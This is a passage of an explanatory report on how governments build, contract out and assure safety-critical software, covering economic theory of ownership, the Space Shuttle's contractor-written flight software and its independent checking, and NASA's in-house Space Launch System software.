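# Government-Built and Contractor-Built Safety-Critical Software: Safety Records, Assurance and Accountability

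## Who builds, who checks and who pays for mistakes

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can cause death, serious injury or the loss of a vehicle. It steers spacecraft and airliners, sets the dose on radiation machines and guides missiles. Governments write some of it themselves, pay firms to write some, buy some as part of a finished service, and certify much more that firms build and sell commercially. The arrangement affects who builds the software, who checks it and who bears the consequences of mistakes. Governments now face a similar choice over high-stakes AI, meaning AI systems whose failure or misuse could cause deaths or damage on a large scale.

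NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) classifies software as safety-critical if it causes or contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, runs a safety-critical function, limits damage after something has gone wrong, or detects, reports and corrects a dangerous state. The definition therefore includes software that runs only in an emergency as well as software that flies the vehicle.

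### Why software is hard to assure

Unlike a steel part, which develops cracks that an inspector can find, software does not wear out. Any fault in it is a design fault, present since the code was written, and a backup computer running the same code will usually fail in the same way. Engineers call an unnoticed fault in software already in use a latent error. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that a software failure leaves no fractured spar for accident investigators. They have to work from design documents, code and logs, which often only the manufacturer has the expertise to read.

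Few serious faults are coding errors. The committee cited a study of fatal accidents in which coding errors accounted for about 3 percent of the failures caused by developers' mistakes. Far more failures begin with wrong or missing requirements. In Afghanistan, a US soldier entered a target's coordinates into a GPS receiver, noticed a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The receiver, as designed, had replaced the target's coordinates with its own position after the battery change. The strike reportedly killed three soldiers.

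Testing cannot fully check safety-critical software, mostly because there are too many possible inputs to try. A routine that accepts just two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input combinations, about 18 billion billion, and a machine running a million tests a second would need some 585,000 years to try them all. Flight software has many more than two inputs, and its behaviour also depends on what happened earlier, so testers can only try a sample. Even this partial testing is expensive. The National Research Council's *Critical Code* (2010), a report on defence software, puts assurance at 30 to 50 percent of the total cost of most projects, which makes it a likely target for anyone trying to cut costs.

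Changes to working software are especially risky. The US Food and Drug Administration studied 3,140 recalls of medical devices between 1992 and 1998 and traced 242 to faulty software. In 192 of those, maintenance on the finished software had introduced the defect. The standard defence is regression testing, in which engineers rerun the old tests after every change to check that nothing has broken.

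### Safety culture

Aircraft software has an excellent record, but the tests its certification standard requires do not obviously explain why. Researchers who compared software certified to the standard's two strictest levels found no discernible difference in remaining faults, although the top level requires an extra, expensive kind of test coverage. The 2007 National Research Council committee suggested that the standard may work indirectly, because developers who know that lives depend on their code and who must satisfy an outside examiner learn to distrust their intuition and value criticism.

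Safety culture means the shared habits that decide whether people in an organisation report, investigate and fix hazards. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986 in their report on the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it more fully as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of everything else. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* web page gives a broader definition that does not mention power plants.

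Under the 1991 definition, sound procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically, safety must override production schedules when the two conflict, and large organisations need internal safety units with a direct line to senior management. The document that sets it out also anticipates the usual reply, "But this is what we do already". A safety culture is easier to claim than to measure, and no single definition has become standard. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, lists definitions including "the way we do things around here".

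### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who employs the programmers | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house development | The agency, often with support contractors | Designs and directs the work | NASA's launch software for its Moon rocket |
| Contracted development | A private firm | Sets the specification, pays, accepts the product | The Space Shuttle's flight software |
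| Bought as a service | A private firm, which also owns the system | Sets requirements and pays for use | SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
| Government-owned company | The company | Owns the company | The Therac-25 radiation machine |
| Private manufacture, government certification | The manufacturer | Checks the product against safety rules | The Boeing 737 MAX |

Real projects mix these arrangements. Support contractors work for private firms but sit inside a government team and take direction from it, so many company employees may have helped write software that an agency calls its own. Checkers can be contractors too. According to a federal award record on the data site G2Xchange, NASA hired a firm to help its lunar-lander software team monitor the other firms building the landers. In the certification arrangement, a regulator may use the manufacturer's own employees to determine whether a product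 meets the rules, which is called delegated certification.

NASA requires its project managers to weigh buying software against building it, and its engineering handbook describes the tradeoffs. A project that buys software depends on the vendor for patches and support, and may get a product that only partly meets its needs. Building in-house gives more control over quality but needs skilled staff and can run late.

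How a firm is paid matters as much as how the work is organised. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the firm's costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays a set sum whatever the work costs. If a design error forces six months of rework, the taxpayer pays under cost-plus and the firm pays under fixed price. Cost-plus therefore gives the firm little reason to save money, while a fixed price gives it a strong one, and the firm may save it by testing less. Neither type of contract by itself determines who pays compensation if the software kills someone.

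A customer can supervise a contractor through oversight, which means inspecting and approving the contractor's work, or through insight, which means mostly watching the contractor's own checks. NASA treats insight as a continuum, from reading quarterly reports to witnessing tests in person. At a minimum, its staff must monitor integration, review whether the contractor's verification is adequate, see the studies behind design choices, audit the development process and attend reviews. Both approaches require access to information and enough in-house technical competence to understand and challenge it. The 2010 National Research Council committee observed that defence contractors work at arm's length from the Pentagon, so officials must negotiate explicitly for the information they need to judge the software, and even a minor change may mean amending the contract.

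Independent verification and validation is checking by people who neither wrote the software nor answer to those who did. Verification confirms that a product matches its written requirements, or in NASA's phrase that "you built it right", while validation confirms that "you built the right thing". The GPS receiver in Afghanistan might well have passed verification, but validation could have caught the problem. NASA's definition calls for technical, managerial and financial independence, which in practice means that the checkers have their own methods, their own chain of command and a budget that the developers do not control. NASA requires such checks on its most critical projects and runs a dedicated programme for them, based in Fairmont, West Virginia.

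### What economic theory predicts

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) set out the best-known theory of when governments should do a job themselves, with prisons chiefly in mind. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes a service good. If a contract did cover everything, they argue, it would make no difference whether the government hired employees or a firm. Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

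In their model a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cost cutting saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. Improvement is worth *β(i)*. Both sides can see these effects, but neither could prove them to a court. The gains, less the effort, are then:

- For society: *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*
- For a private owner: *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*
- For a public manager: *(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*

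The private owner keeps the whole saving from cutting costs and ignores the harm it does, *b(e)*, because cutting costs needs nobody's permission. The owner earns money from an improvement only if the government agrees to pay for it, and the two split its value equally. A public manager needs permission for everything, so *b(e)* is considered in the bargaining, but the manager receives only a small part of any gain. The factor *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how hard the manager is to replace.

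A hypothetical firm maintains the software of a medical pump for a fixed price, under a contract that requires "adequate testing". Rerunning the regression tests before the next release would cost $200,000. Skipping them raises the chance of a fatal fault by 0.5 percentage points. Such a fault would cost patients and the public $100 million, so the expected harm is $500,000. By skipping the tests, the firm saves $200,000, breaks no clause that a court could enforce, and leaves society an expected $300,000 worse off. Running the tests would save the firm money only if lawsuits and lost business made it bear more than 40 percent of the harm.

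The table adds three other ideas the same people might have. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, assuming a public manager collects a quarter of any net gain (*λ* = ½).

| Idea | Saving or improvement | Harm to others | Effort | Society | Private firm | Public manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the regression tests | 200 | 500 | 0 | −300 | +200 | Agency refuses |
| Switch to cheaper testers | 200 | 160 | 120 | −80 | +80 | −110 |
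| Automate the paperwork | 200 | 0 | 120 | +80 | +80 | −70 |
| Build a better fault detector | 300 | 0 | 120 | +180 | +30 | −45 |

The firm carries out all four ideas and the public manager none. Together, the firm's choices lose society $120,000, but without the skipped tests society would have gained $180,000. Hart and colleagues prove more generally that private provision always costs less, while its quality may be higher or lower. They favour public provision when cost cutting does nearly as much harm as it saves, and either improvements matter little or public employees have almost as strong an incentive to make them as a firm has. Where cost cutting does little harm, they favour the private firm. Their formal results assume that cuts save more than the harm they do, as with the cheaper testers. This excludes cuts like the skipped regression tests, though they note that these would be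 easy to analyse. The model also leaves out cost-plus contracts.

On weapons they favour private firms, because the government can specify performance in the contract and because innovation is so valuable. The first reason is weaker for software. A buyer can specify and measure a missile's range, but nobody can measure the absence of latent errors, and the worst faults are often in the specification itself. The model also assumes that the customer can at least see when a contractor cuts corners, but a customer that relies on light insight may never learn that anyone skipped a test.

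Detecting a contractor's breach may not prevent harm if the government does not fully enforce the contract. Hart and colleagues describe a private detention centre in New Jersey whose operator broke the training terms of its contract with the US immigration service. The service did not do all it could to enforce those terms, and a riot followed in 1995.

### The opposite worries

The model includes only one of government's failings, weak incentives. Another is the soft budget, meaning that an agency can get more money to cover an overrun that might bankrupt a firm. In 2005 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, who reports to both the department and Congress, was tracking 16 major projects of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Eleven were over budget, by more than $5.6 billion in total, and nine were between two and twelve years late. The 2007 National Research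 Council committee reported that software was the main reason. These were acquisition projects, so the figures are stronger evidence of the FAA's failings as a customer than as a programmer.

Lack of competition is another worry, and it can arise with contractors as well as government. Hart and colleagues distinguish ownership from competition, since several public bodies can compete for a job and a private firm can hold a monopoly. A firm that has written the only flight software for a vehicle is hard to replace. Politics can also bias the choice between government and contractors in either direction. In Hart and colleagues' account, a corrupt politician prefers to privatise because a contract brings a bigger bribe than a public job, while a politician who rewards supporters with jobs keeps too much work in-house.

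The most direct safety concern is that an agency may judge its own work. The FAA runs American air traffic control and also certifies the systems its controllers use, whoever wrote the code. On September 14, 2004, the voice system at its Palmdale centre in California shut down when a countdown timer reached zero, and controllers lost contact with aircraft over a wide area. The backup failed within a minute. Aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and only their onboard collision-avoidance systems prevented a crash. The FAA had known about the bug and was distributing a patch. It had ordered a restart every 30 days in the meantime, but staff had not carried out the order.

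### Three questions for every case

The first measure is the safety record, meaning how many people the software harmed and over how much use. The National Research Council committee found very little systematic data on software failures, and accidents usually have several causes, so a clean record over a few flights proves little.

The next step is to establish how the software was assured: who tested it, who employed the testers, whether they could delay a release, and whether anyone checked the requirements as well as the code.

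Accountability covers who paid for the repairs, who bore the harm, and who had the power to investigate and punish. It can work perversely. In 2001 a radiotherapy planning system in Panama accepted invalid data without a warning, and patients received massive overdoses. Prosecutors charged the therapists who had entered the data.

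## The Space Shuttle's flight software, written by contractors beside NASA

The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable spaceplane, flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Accidents killed the crews of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, but software caused neither. The Shuttle could not fly without its computers because the pilot's stick had no mechanical link to the control surfaces. Andrew Klausman, who managed the backup software for a contractor, estimated in SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* that 120 milliseconds without control could destroy the vehicle. Private firms wrote the onboard code under contract, and the firm with the largest share worked a short distance from the NASA engineers who supplied its requirements.

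### IBM in Houston and Rockwell in California

NASA's managers had learned from the Apollo Moon programme that distance made software hard to supervise. A laboratory at MIT in Massachusetts wrote Apollo's onboard programs, while the engineers who had to approve them worked in Houston. For the Shuttle, NASA gave the main flight program to IBM instead of including it in Rockwell's contract to build the vehicle. IBM already had several hundred people working on Mission Control in a building near Johnson Space Center, NASA's Houston base, and it enlarged that workforce. It had also programmed the computers of Skylab, an early American space station, which NASA's *The Flight of STS-1* treats as a foundation for its work on the Shuttle. IBM knew little about flying aircraft, so Rockwell had to teach it a good deal about flight control.

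The Shuttle's flight software was about 30 times the size of the software for the Saturn V Moon rocket, according to *Design, development, integration*, a 1984 paper on the project. During launch and landing, four computers ran IBM's program in step, taking in the same data and issuing the same commands, so that the rest could carry on if one broke down. Because a fault in the program would affect all four, NASA had Rockwell independently write a second, much smaller program for a fifth computer. This computer tracked the flight, but its commands took effect only if an astronaut pressed a switch, which no crew ever had to do in flight.

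The backup software added a new risk because it had to exchange data with the primary software. On April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the first Shuttle was due to launch, the crew could not start the backup alongside the primary software, and NASA postponed the flight by two days. A small timing error in the primary software caused the failure. John Garman, a NASA software manager, explained in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) that the backup could never have started properly with the primary computers running as they were that morning.

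### How the team looked for errors

Spector and Gifford interviewed the IBM managers in charge for *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (1984). NASA's requirements were mostly in prose, and the most detailed level filled about 20 volumes. Any later change to the code needed either a change request for a new function or a discrepancy report for an error, and a NASA control board ruled on both. Programmers then inspected each other's designs and code before running anything.

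IBM put its verifiers, the people who tested the finished code, under different senior managers from the programmers. There were about 80 verifiers to 100 developers, and the verifiers assumed that nobody had tested the software before them. For the first flight, about 50 people spent two years testing guidance, navigation and control alone, and built some 1,000 test cases. Jack Clemons, who ran both groups by the time he was interviewed, found that verifiers who also read the code caught many more errors per person than those who only ran tests. More than half of the errors they caught came from reading. He said that if he were starting again, he would make independent code reading mandatory.

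IBM promised "error-free" software, but Clemons defined this as complete conformity to NASA's requirements, so the promise covered verification and not validation.

The software was then tested in two more places that IBM did not control. Rockwell staff ran it with real flight hardware in a NASA laboratory, and instructors at the astronauts' training simulator ran it through strange combinations of failures. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, counted 17 coding errors after 1981 that could have destroyed the vehicle and that got as far as a release for outside testing or training. The programming team found ten of these. Four were found in the crew simulator and two in the hardware laboratory, and another firm working for NASA found the last by reading the code. Orr had tested the software for IBM before the first flight and stayed with the project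 for decades, so he had both inside knowledge and an interest in its reputation.

One of the errors found in the simulator came from a trivial change. In 1982 a programmer replaced a fixed acceleration limit of 0.05 g with a value that NASA could adjust for each mission. The first value supplied was 1.61, the same limit in feet per second squared, but the software read it as 1.61 g. IBM had inspected the code but released the change without testing it. Astronauts discovered the error in training, when a fuel dump did not stop when it should have.

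The team recorded every error, its severity, when it had entered the code and why each later check had missed it. It then changed the checks and searched the rest of the software for the same kind of mistake. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), by a National Research Council committee under the computer scientist Nancy Leveson, reports that, by IBM's figures, the company's own checks caught about 80 percent of errors before it assembled a new version and 98 percent before the version's first release.

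### The simulator lock-up of September 1981

The best-known of these searches began with a fuel spill. It loosened heat-shield tiles on the Shuttle before its second flight, and the crew used the delay to practise emergencies in the Houston simulator. On September 30, 1981, they rehearsed an emergency landing at Rota, Spain, after the failure of all three main engines. Orr reconstructs what happened inside the computers:

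1. One module redirected fuel from the larger manoeuvring engines to the small steering jets. It needed several passes to finish, and a stored number told it which block of code to run on each pass.
2. The second engine failure started the module. The third came within about a second and a half and started it again, before it had completed its opening steps.
3. Nothing reset the stored number, which no longer matched any block. The code had no check for such a value, so the computer jumped to an unrelated part of the program and began executing whatever it found there.
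4. These stray instructions corrupted a status record. It now showed an arithmetic overflow, and a warning signal that the flight software normally kept off was on.
5. The operating system detected the overflow, logged it, restored the corrupted record and detected the overflow again, every 345 microseconds. Nothing else could run.

All four computers had the same code and data, so all four froze at once, and large X's covered the crew's displays. The astronauts switched to Rockwell's backup after about ten seconds, and it worked. The software on the first flight, in April, had the same fault. Orr puts the chance that it would have caused a failure then at less than 1 in 240, since only engine failures with very particular timing would have triggered it.

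IBM's managers noticed that the fault resembled three or four milder ones, all in modules that needed several passes and malfunctioned when interrupted and restarted. They gave the old error reports to three recent graduates, who took about a week and a half to write seven questions for reviewing such modules. In a trial on a handful of modules, other staff using the questions found every known fault, along with a few false alarms. The whole organisation then applied the questions to all of the code and found about 35 suspected errors, of which 17 were real. One was serious because, after a hold in the countdown, the software could have lost its safety checks on the booster rockets during ascent. IBM corrected that error before the second flight.

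The 1981 search missed another restart fault in the same fuel-routing code, which IBM's verifiers found in March 1986. The fault had been there since before the first flight. It could have left the steering jets without propellant, and the backup could not have recovered from it. According to the error report, the 1981 search should have caught it. A reviewer had apparently looked at the right variable but dismissed the problem because the requirements for that kind of emergency were confusing.

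### The 1984 launch hold

In July 1984 IBM questioned the timing of two commands, "arm" and "fire", that the software sent to the electronic box that separated the booster rockets and fuel tank from the Shuttle. If two software modules ran in the same 40-millisecond cycle, the interval between the commands would change. Engineers at first expected the box to tolerate the change, but NASA had it tested anyway. On August 27, hours before the planned launch of STS-41D, the test showed that it would not, and flight preparations stopped. IBM wrote a correction, test teams around the country tested it, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle project office at Johnson, added a day so that people could look for anything they had missed. The Shuttle flew on August 30.

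Orr concludes that the management process worked perfectly, and in August it did. IBM reported a doubt about its own software, and NASA paid for a test and delayed a launch because of the result. But NASA had already tried to launch the same mission on June 26, after the normal process had missed the fault. A main engine shutdown unrelated to the software stopped that countdown within six seconds of liftoff. Orr estimates that the fault had a 1 in 6 chance of occurring on that flight, and that the crew would have had about four seconds to engage the backup. The vehicle stayed on the ground long enough for IBM to raise the question only because of the unrelated shutdown.

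### Challenger and the record of errors

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, criticised NASA's whole safety organisation. According to the National Academies' summary, the commission's complaints included cuts to safety staff, safety offices that were not independent of the managers they were supposed to check, and complacency after NASA declared the Shuttle operational.

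The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, described the software group's checking and attitude as "of the highest quality". The verifiers acted as adversaries of the programmers, and the group treated an error found late in testing as a serious event that it had to explain. In the work on the boosters and main engines, by contrast, he saw people gradually fooling themselves as they lowered their standards. NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers told him it was closer to 1 in 100. Managers had also begun to suggest that such extensive and expensive software testing was no longer necessary. Feynman thought NASA should resist cutting it, because even a small change to one part of a program can disturb another part in subtle ways.

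The software was far from free of errors when Feynman examined it. Orr's figures cover its whole life:

| Period | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Before the first flight (April 1981) | 2,764 errors, of which perhaps 55 could have destroyed the vehicle |
| At the time of Challenger (January 1986) | More than 300 latent errors, which came to light over the next 25 years |
| While the Shuttle was grounded (1986 to 1988) | Five vehicle-threatening errors in software that had already flown |
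| After flights resumed (September 1988) | No further vehicle-threatening errors in software that had flown |

The figure of 55 is an estimate. Nobody graded errors by severity before the first flight, so Orr applied the later rate of about 1 in 50. Computer time for testing was scarce in those years. As a young verifier, Orr had three hours each weekend for a test that took 18 hours, so a single run needed six or seven weeks. Much of the improvement after 1986 came from work done during the grounding, when IBM and other contractors reread the code with past mistakes in mind and used the simulators more heavily.

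In NASA's risk models, the chance that a software error would destroy the Shuttle during ascent and kill the crew fell from 1 in 600 on the first flight to 1 in 4,400 near the end of the programme. Over the same period, the estimated risk of losing the vehicle and crew from any cause fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90. Software therefore accounted for about 2 percent of the estimated risk both on the first flight and near the end of the programme. These are model estimates, and 135 flights are too few to confirm a risk of 1 in 4,400.

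The rate of new faults also became very low. *An Introduction to Software Engineering and Fault Tolerance* (2010) repeats the journalist Charles Fishman's count of 17 faults in 11 successive versions. NASA's versions between 1983 and 1991 changed an average of about 10,800 lines each. If the versions Fishman counted changed a similar number of lines, the rate was roughly 0.14 faults per thousand changed lines. This includes only faults that somebody found. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), who studied 22 releases of the software, also warn that some of the usual defect measures do not suit a program that grows by constant revision.

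*The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software* (Hickey, Klausman and colleagues, 2011), written by members of the team, calls the defect rate one of the lowest in the industry. The team also did well against an outside standard, Carnegie Mellon University's Capability Maturity Model, which grades how software organisations work rather than the software they produce. Appraisers placed the team at Level 5, where an organisation measures its own process and keeps improving it. At Level 1, the lowest grade, work is improvised.

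### The dispute over independent checking

IBM's verifiers were separate from its programmers, but both groups worked for IBM. After Challenger, a National Research Council panel and a committee of the House of Representatives objected that this was not real independence. In 1988 NASA hired another firm, Intermetrics, to provide independent verification and validation. Its team began with 40 people and had shrunk to 24 by 1992, when the Shuttle Program Office planned to end the work. The work cost $3.2 million a year, out of roughly $100 million for developing and checking the flight software. The office conceded that it was useful but argued that the software and the process had matured, and that the money could do more good elsewhere.

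NASA asked the National Research Council to review the question, and in July 1992 Leveson's committee advised it to keep Intermetrics checking the software. Intermetrics had written or prompted 37 discrepancy reports, 12 of them on errors that could have destroyed the vehicle. Four of those 12 errors concerned the connection between IBM's program and Rockwell's, which neither firm had reason to examine as a whole. One of the four could have shut down all three main engines.

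This count is hard to reconcile with Orr's, which credits Intermetrics with finding none of the 17 severe errors. The counts probably differ partly because Orr listed only coding errors in IBM's program, while Intermetrics also examined the backup software and the requirements. IBM objected to the committee's statement that the process was inadequate without independent checking. The committee replied that it had judged the process as a whole and that it hoped such a "parochial attitude" was not typical.

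The committee also argued that $3.2 million was small beside the $2 billion cost of a replacement Shuttle. The checkers would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of losing a vehicle by 1 in 625. At eight flights a year, NASA's early estimate of software risk comes to about 1 in 75 a year, so the checkers would have had to remove only an eighth of it to break even. Its late estimate comes to about 1 in 550 a year, so they would have had to remove nearly all of it. Counting only the price of the vehicle, the Program Office's position was less careless than it looks. The case for the checkers is stronger once the calculation includes seven lives and a grounding of two years or more. The late estimate also describes software that had already benefited from the checkers' work.

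An incident in May 1992, on the first flight of the Shuttle Endeavour, strengthened the committee's case. Astronauts were chasing a stranded Intelsat communications satellite when the routine that calculated their rendezvous failed to reach an answer, because it was comparing very precise numbers with limits that the computer stored less precisely. The crew nearly abandoned the rescue before controllers found a way round the problem. IBM had coded the routine exactly as NASA's requirements specified, and the organisations involved blamed each other. Intermetrics had earlier built a tool that found more than 3,400 places where the software mixed numbers of different precision. To save money, NASA had limited the detailed follow-up to functions it classed as safety-critical, which did not include this routine.

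NASA made the independent checking permanent. The committee's final report called the software and its development mostly excellent, but found weaknesses on NASA's side of the contract:

- The checkers were technically independent, but the Program Office still controlled their budget and decided what they could examine.
- NASA gave its software contractors no common coding or checking rules, and some contractors treated their own procedures as trade secrets.
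- Contractors' inspections paid little attention to rare combinations of failures, the source of most of the severe errors that had flown.
- A single civil servant handled software safety, which was not enough to "do more than just attend meetings".
- NASA assigned several important duties to the "flight software community", meaning everyone involved, and the committee's experience was that nobody then takes responsibility.

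The committee urged NASA to keep as much in-house capability as possible. It pointed out that NASA would have to explain any software failure to Congress, no matter who had written the code.

### Four employers in five years

The work depended on experienced staff. In 1992 IBM's 153 Shuttle software staff averaged 13 years of experience, and IBM estimated that a newcomer needed at least two years to understand the program. The committee found that much of the process was unwritten and that staff learned it from one another on the job.

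The team then changed owners three times. IBM sold its federal business to Loral, a defence company, in 1994. Lockheed Martin bought most of Loral in 1996, and in 1998 the software work moved to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Boeing that by then ran most Shuttle operations. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, reports that the project had problems with morale and workforce stability, which were worst between 1993 and 1998, when the aerospace industry was consolidating. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) put the team at about 275 people, who maintained about 2 million lines of code, including the programs used on the ground.

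United Space Alliance (2001) reported that no critical error in the primary software had appeared in flight in 20 years, and that the few lesser errors had never prevented a mission from meeting an objective. This is a contractor's account of its own product, but it agrees with Orr's later list. The written process, the error records and the outside checkers all remained in place through the changes of ownership, and enough of the staff seem to have stayed too.

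### Columbia and NASA's lost competence

The rest of the Shuttle programme fared worse over the same decade. Funding cuts and experiments with less bureaucracy brought NASA occasional successes in the 1990s but also more failures, according to NASA's own magazine (NASA, 2013). In 1996 the agency handed the Shuttle's daily operations to United Space Alliance under a single contract. An advisory team had recommended this the year before because it considered the Shuttle a mature system. NASA cut its own staff and moved from oversight towards insight. By 2000 outside reviewers were warning that NASA needed more people and money to stop the erosion of work critical to flight safety.

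On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch and made a hole in the heat shield. Engineers had seen the strike on film and worried about it while the crew was in orbit. NASA's managers took comfort from an analysis by Boeing, a contractor, but the engineers who produced it had only recently taken over the task from colleagues in California and had little experience with the computer model they used.

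The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the idea that the Shuttle had ever been a mature, routine vehicle. It found that years of staff cuts and outsourcing had removed the layers of experience and hands-on knowledge that once let NASA check its contractors' work. The safety offices still depended on funding from the programme they were meant to check, much as they had before Challenger. Contracting out alone does not explain why the software fared differently, since United Space Alliance employed the software team too. But a second firm also looked for errors in the software, and NASA had kept testing it itself.

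The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, to approve any departure from technical requirements. Leveson's committee had asked for the same kind of separation for the software checkers ten years earlier.

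## NASA's own launch software for the Moon rocket

In 2011, the year the Shuttle retired, NASA began work on the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Artemis missions to the Moon. Contractors had written the Shuttle's flight software, but NASA developed the new rocket's flight software in-house, at Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama. Kennedy Space Center in Florida ran a separate project for the ground software that fuels the rocket and conducts the countdown. By 2016, the ground software was so late and so far over budget that NASA's inspector general urged the agency to consider replacing it. NASA used both the flight and ground software to launch four astronauts towards the Moon on April 1, 2026.

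### The first eight minutes

Three identical computers near the top of the rocket's core stage run the flight software together, so the rocket can lose one and keep flying. The program has about 50,000 lines, and its main job ends when the core stage's engines shut down, about eight minutes into the flight. Sloss (2023), in *NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch*, an article for the news site NASASpaceflight, sets out the steps:

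1. Thirty-three seconds before liftoff, the ground computers give the rocket permission to launch itself. Three seconds later its own software takes over the countdown, checks that the rocket's systems are within limits and then starts the main engines.
2. At zero, the software fires the two solid-fuel boosters.
3. Until the boosters drop away, about two minutes later, the rocket follows a steering plan that engineers have adjusted for that day's winds.
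4. The software then keeps recalculating its route to a chosen orbit and picks the moment to shut down the engines.
5. The upper stage separates and flies on under its own software.

United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, manages the upper stage's software, and Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor for Orion, the crew capsule. NASA's in-house program therefore covers only the first part of the trip. During that part, it also checks for problems that could require abandoning the flight, such as the rocket turning too fast or a critical electronic unit failing.

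### How Marshall tested the flight software

NASA's engineers began writing the code in June 2012 on test computers from Boeing, according to *Nasa begins development of Space Launch System flight software* (2012). In a laboratory at Marshall, they run the software through simulated launches, some normal and some with failures or unusual conditions. The value of these tests depends on whether the engineers thought of the right failures. Each scenario is a test case, and a test procedure uses a set of cases to check particular requirements. NASA reported that the team completed 179 procedures with about 58,000 cases in the two weeks ending on May 15, 2023, compared with 72 procedures and 9,500 cases in the previous round, in 2022. Between the two rounds, the team added scenarios based on the rocket's first flight.

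NASA also tested the software on the rocket's core stage. In March 2021, the stage fired its engines for eight minutes under the control of its own computers while held down on a test stand in Mississippi. Engineers then updated the software based on what they learned.

Outside advisers worried more about how the rocket, the capsule and the ground system would work together. Sloss (2020), in *ASAP urges NASA to build cross-program computer test capability for Artemis*, reported that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had "grave concern" about NASA's plans for end-to-end software testing. Software faults had spoiled the first test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule the year before. Each of the three Artemis programmes tested its own software against emulators, which imitate the other programmes' equipment, and no laboratory tested all the real systems together.

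NASA replied that it was testing the whole system, and that an independent review had already led the programmes to add more end-to-end tests. Some of the worst errors on the Shuttle were found at the boundary between two contractors' software. NASA managed the boundaries itself on Artemis, and the White House's 2021 budget request included about $75 million for that work, out of roughly $4 billion for the three programmes.

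*This Is How NASA Covers Up SLS Software Safety Issues (Update)*, a post on the watchdog blog NASA Watch, quotes a former software safety specialist who made the more serious allegation that people at Marshall had ignored safety findings about the flight software. The post gives few specifics, and some readers doubted the account.

The software first flew on November 16, 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. Sloss found that NASA's team had seen no faults in it. The engines shut down 40 milliseconds earlier than predicted, which left the rocket's speed 2.1 metres per second below plan, an accuracy of 99.974 percent. The software that determines whether to abandon a flight ran only in a monitoring mode.

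Artemis II carried Reid Wiseman, Victor Glover, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen around the Moon and splashed down on April 10, 2026. NASA (2026) reported in its early assessment that the rocket had put the capsule precisely where intended.

### Draper and the meaning of "in-house"

Draper, a non-profit engineering company, grew out of the MIT laboratory that programmed Apollo's onboard computers. After Artemis II, Draper said that its staff had "led the NASA in-house Flight Software (FSW) development" for the SLS. It said it had also worked on the steering algorithm and on the software that keeps the rocket running when a component fails.

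Draper is advertising its own contribution here, and it doesn't say how many programmers it supplied. Sloss identifies two other people as NASA's technical leads, Shaun Phillips for the flight software and Dan Mitchell for the rocket's wider avionics. Both accounts could be true if Draper's people ran the programming from day to day while NASA's engineers set the requirements and approved each release. Contractors also worked on the testing. An employee of Davidson, an engineering firm in Huntsville, spoke of "our test program" when describing the Marshall laboratory where engineers run the software on the rocket's electronics.

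In-house therefore means that NASA kept the decisions a contract would have left to a firm, such as whether to pay for another round of tests, not that only civil servants wrote or tested the code. It also means that NASA cannot blame a supplier for a bad product. It is less certain whether the arrangement rebuilds NASA's competence. The Columbia investigators had found that NASA lost its hands-on knowledge through outsourcing, and if Draper's staff led the programming, some of that knowledge could again leave with a contractor.

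### Kennedy's third attempt at a new launch system

The Spaceport Command and Control System (SCCS) controls pumps, valves, motors and power supplies on the ground, and monitors the rocket and capsule during launch preparations. Heiney, writing for NASA, reports that the rocket, capsule and ground equipment together produce about 100 megabytes of data a second at liftoff.

NASA had already tried twice to replace Kennedy's launch software, which dated from the 1970s. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Spaceport Command and Control System* (2016) describes both attempts. The first, a joint project with Harris Corporation, began in 1989, and NASA cut the contract from $355 million to about $260 million in 1994 when budgets shrank. The second began in 1996 with a budget of $206 million and a five-year schedule. By August 2002 an internal team thought it could cost $533 million and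 finish four years late. The new system was supposed to halve operating costs, but the team concluded that it could cost $15 million a year more to run than the old one. NASA cancelled the project the next month after spending $273 million. According to the audit, NASA spent more than $500 million on the two projects between 1995 and 2002. The Shuttle used the original system until its last flight.

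The third attempt began in 2005 as part of an earlier Moon programme. Managers could write the system themselves, buy a finished one or combine the two. In June 2006 they chose to buy several commercial products and write the code, called glue-ware, to join them. They did not want to depend on a single supplier that might go out of business or stop supporting its product. They also could not have used any commercial system unaltered, because Orion used a communications protocol that Kennedy had developed itself. Managers expected joining the products to be fairly quick and simple.

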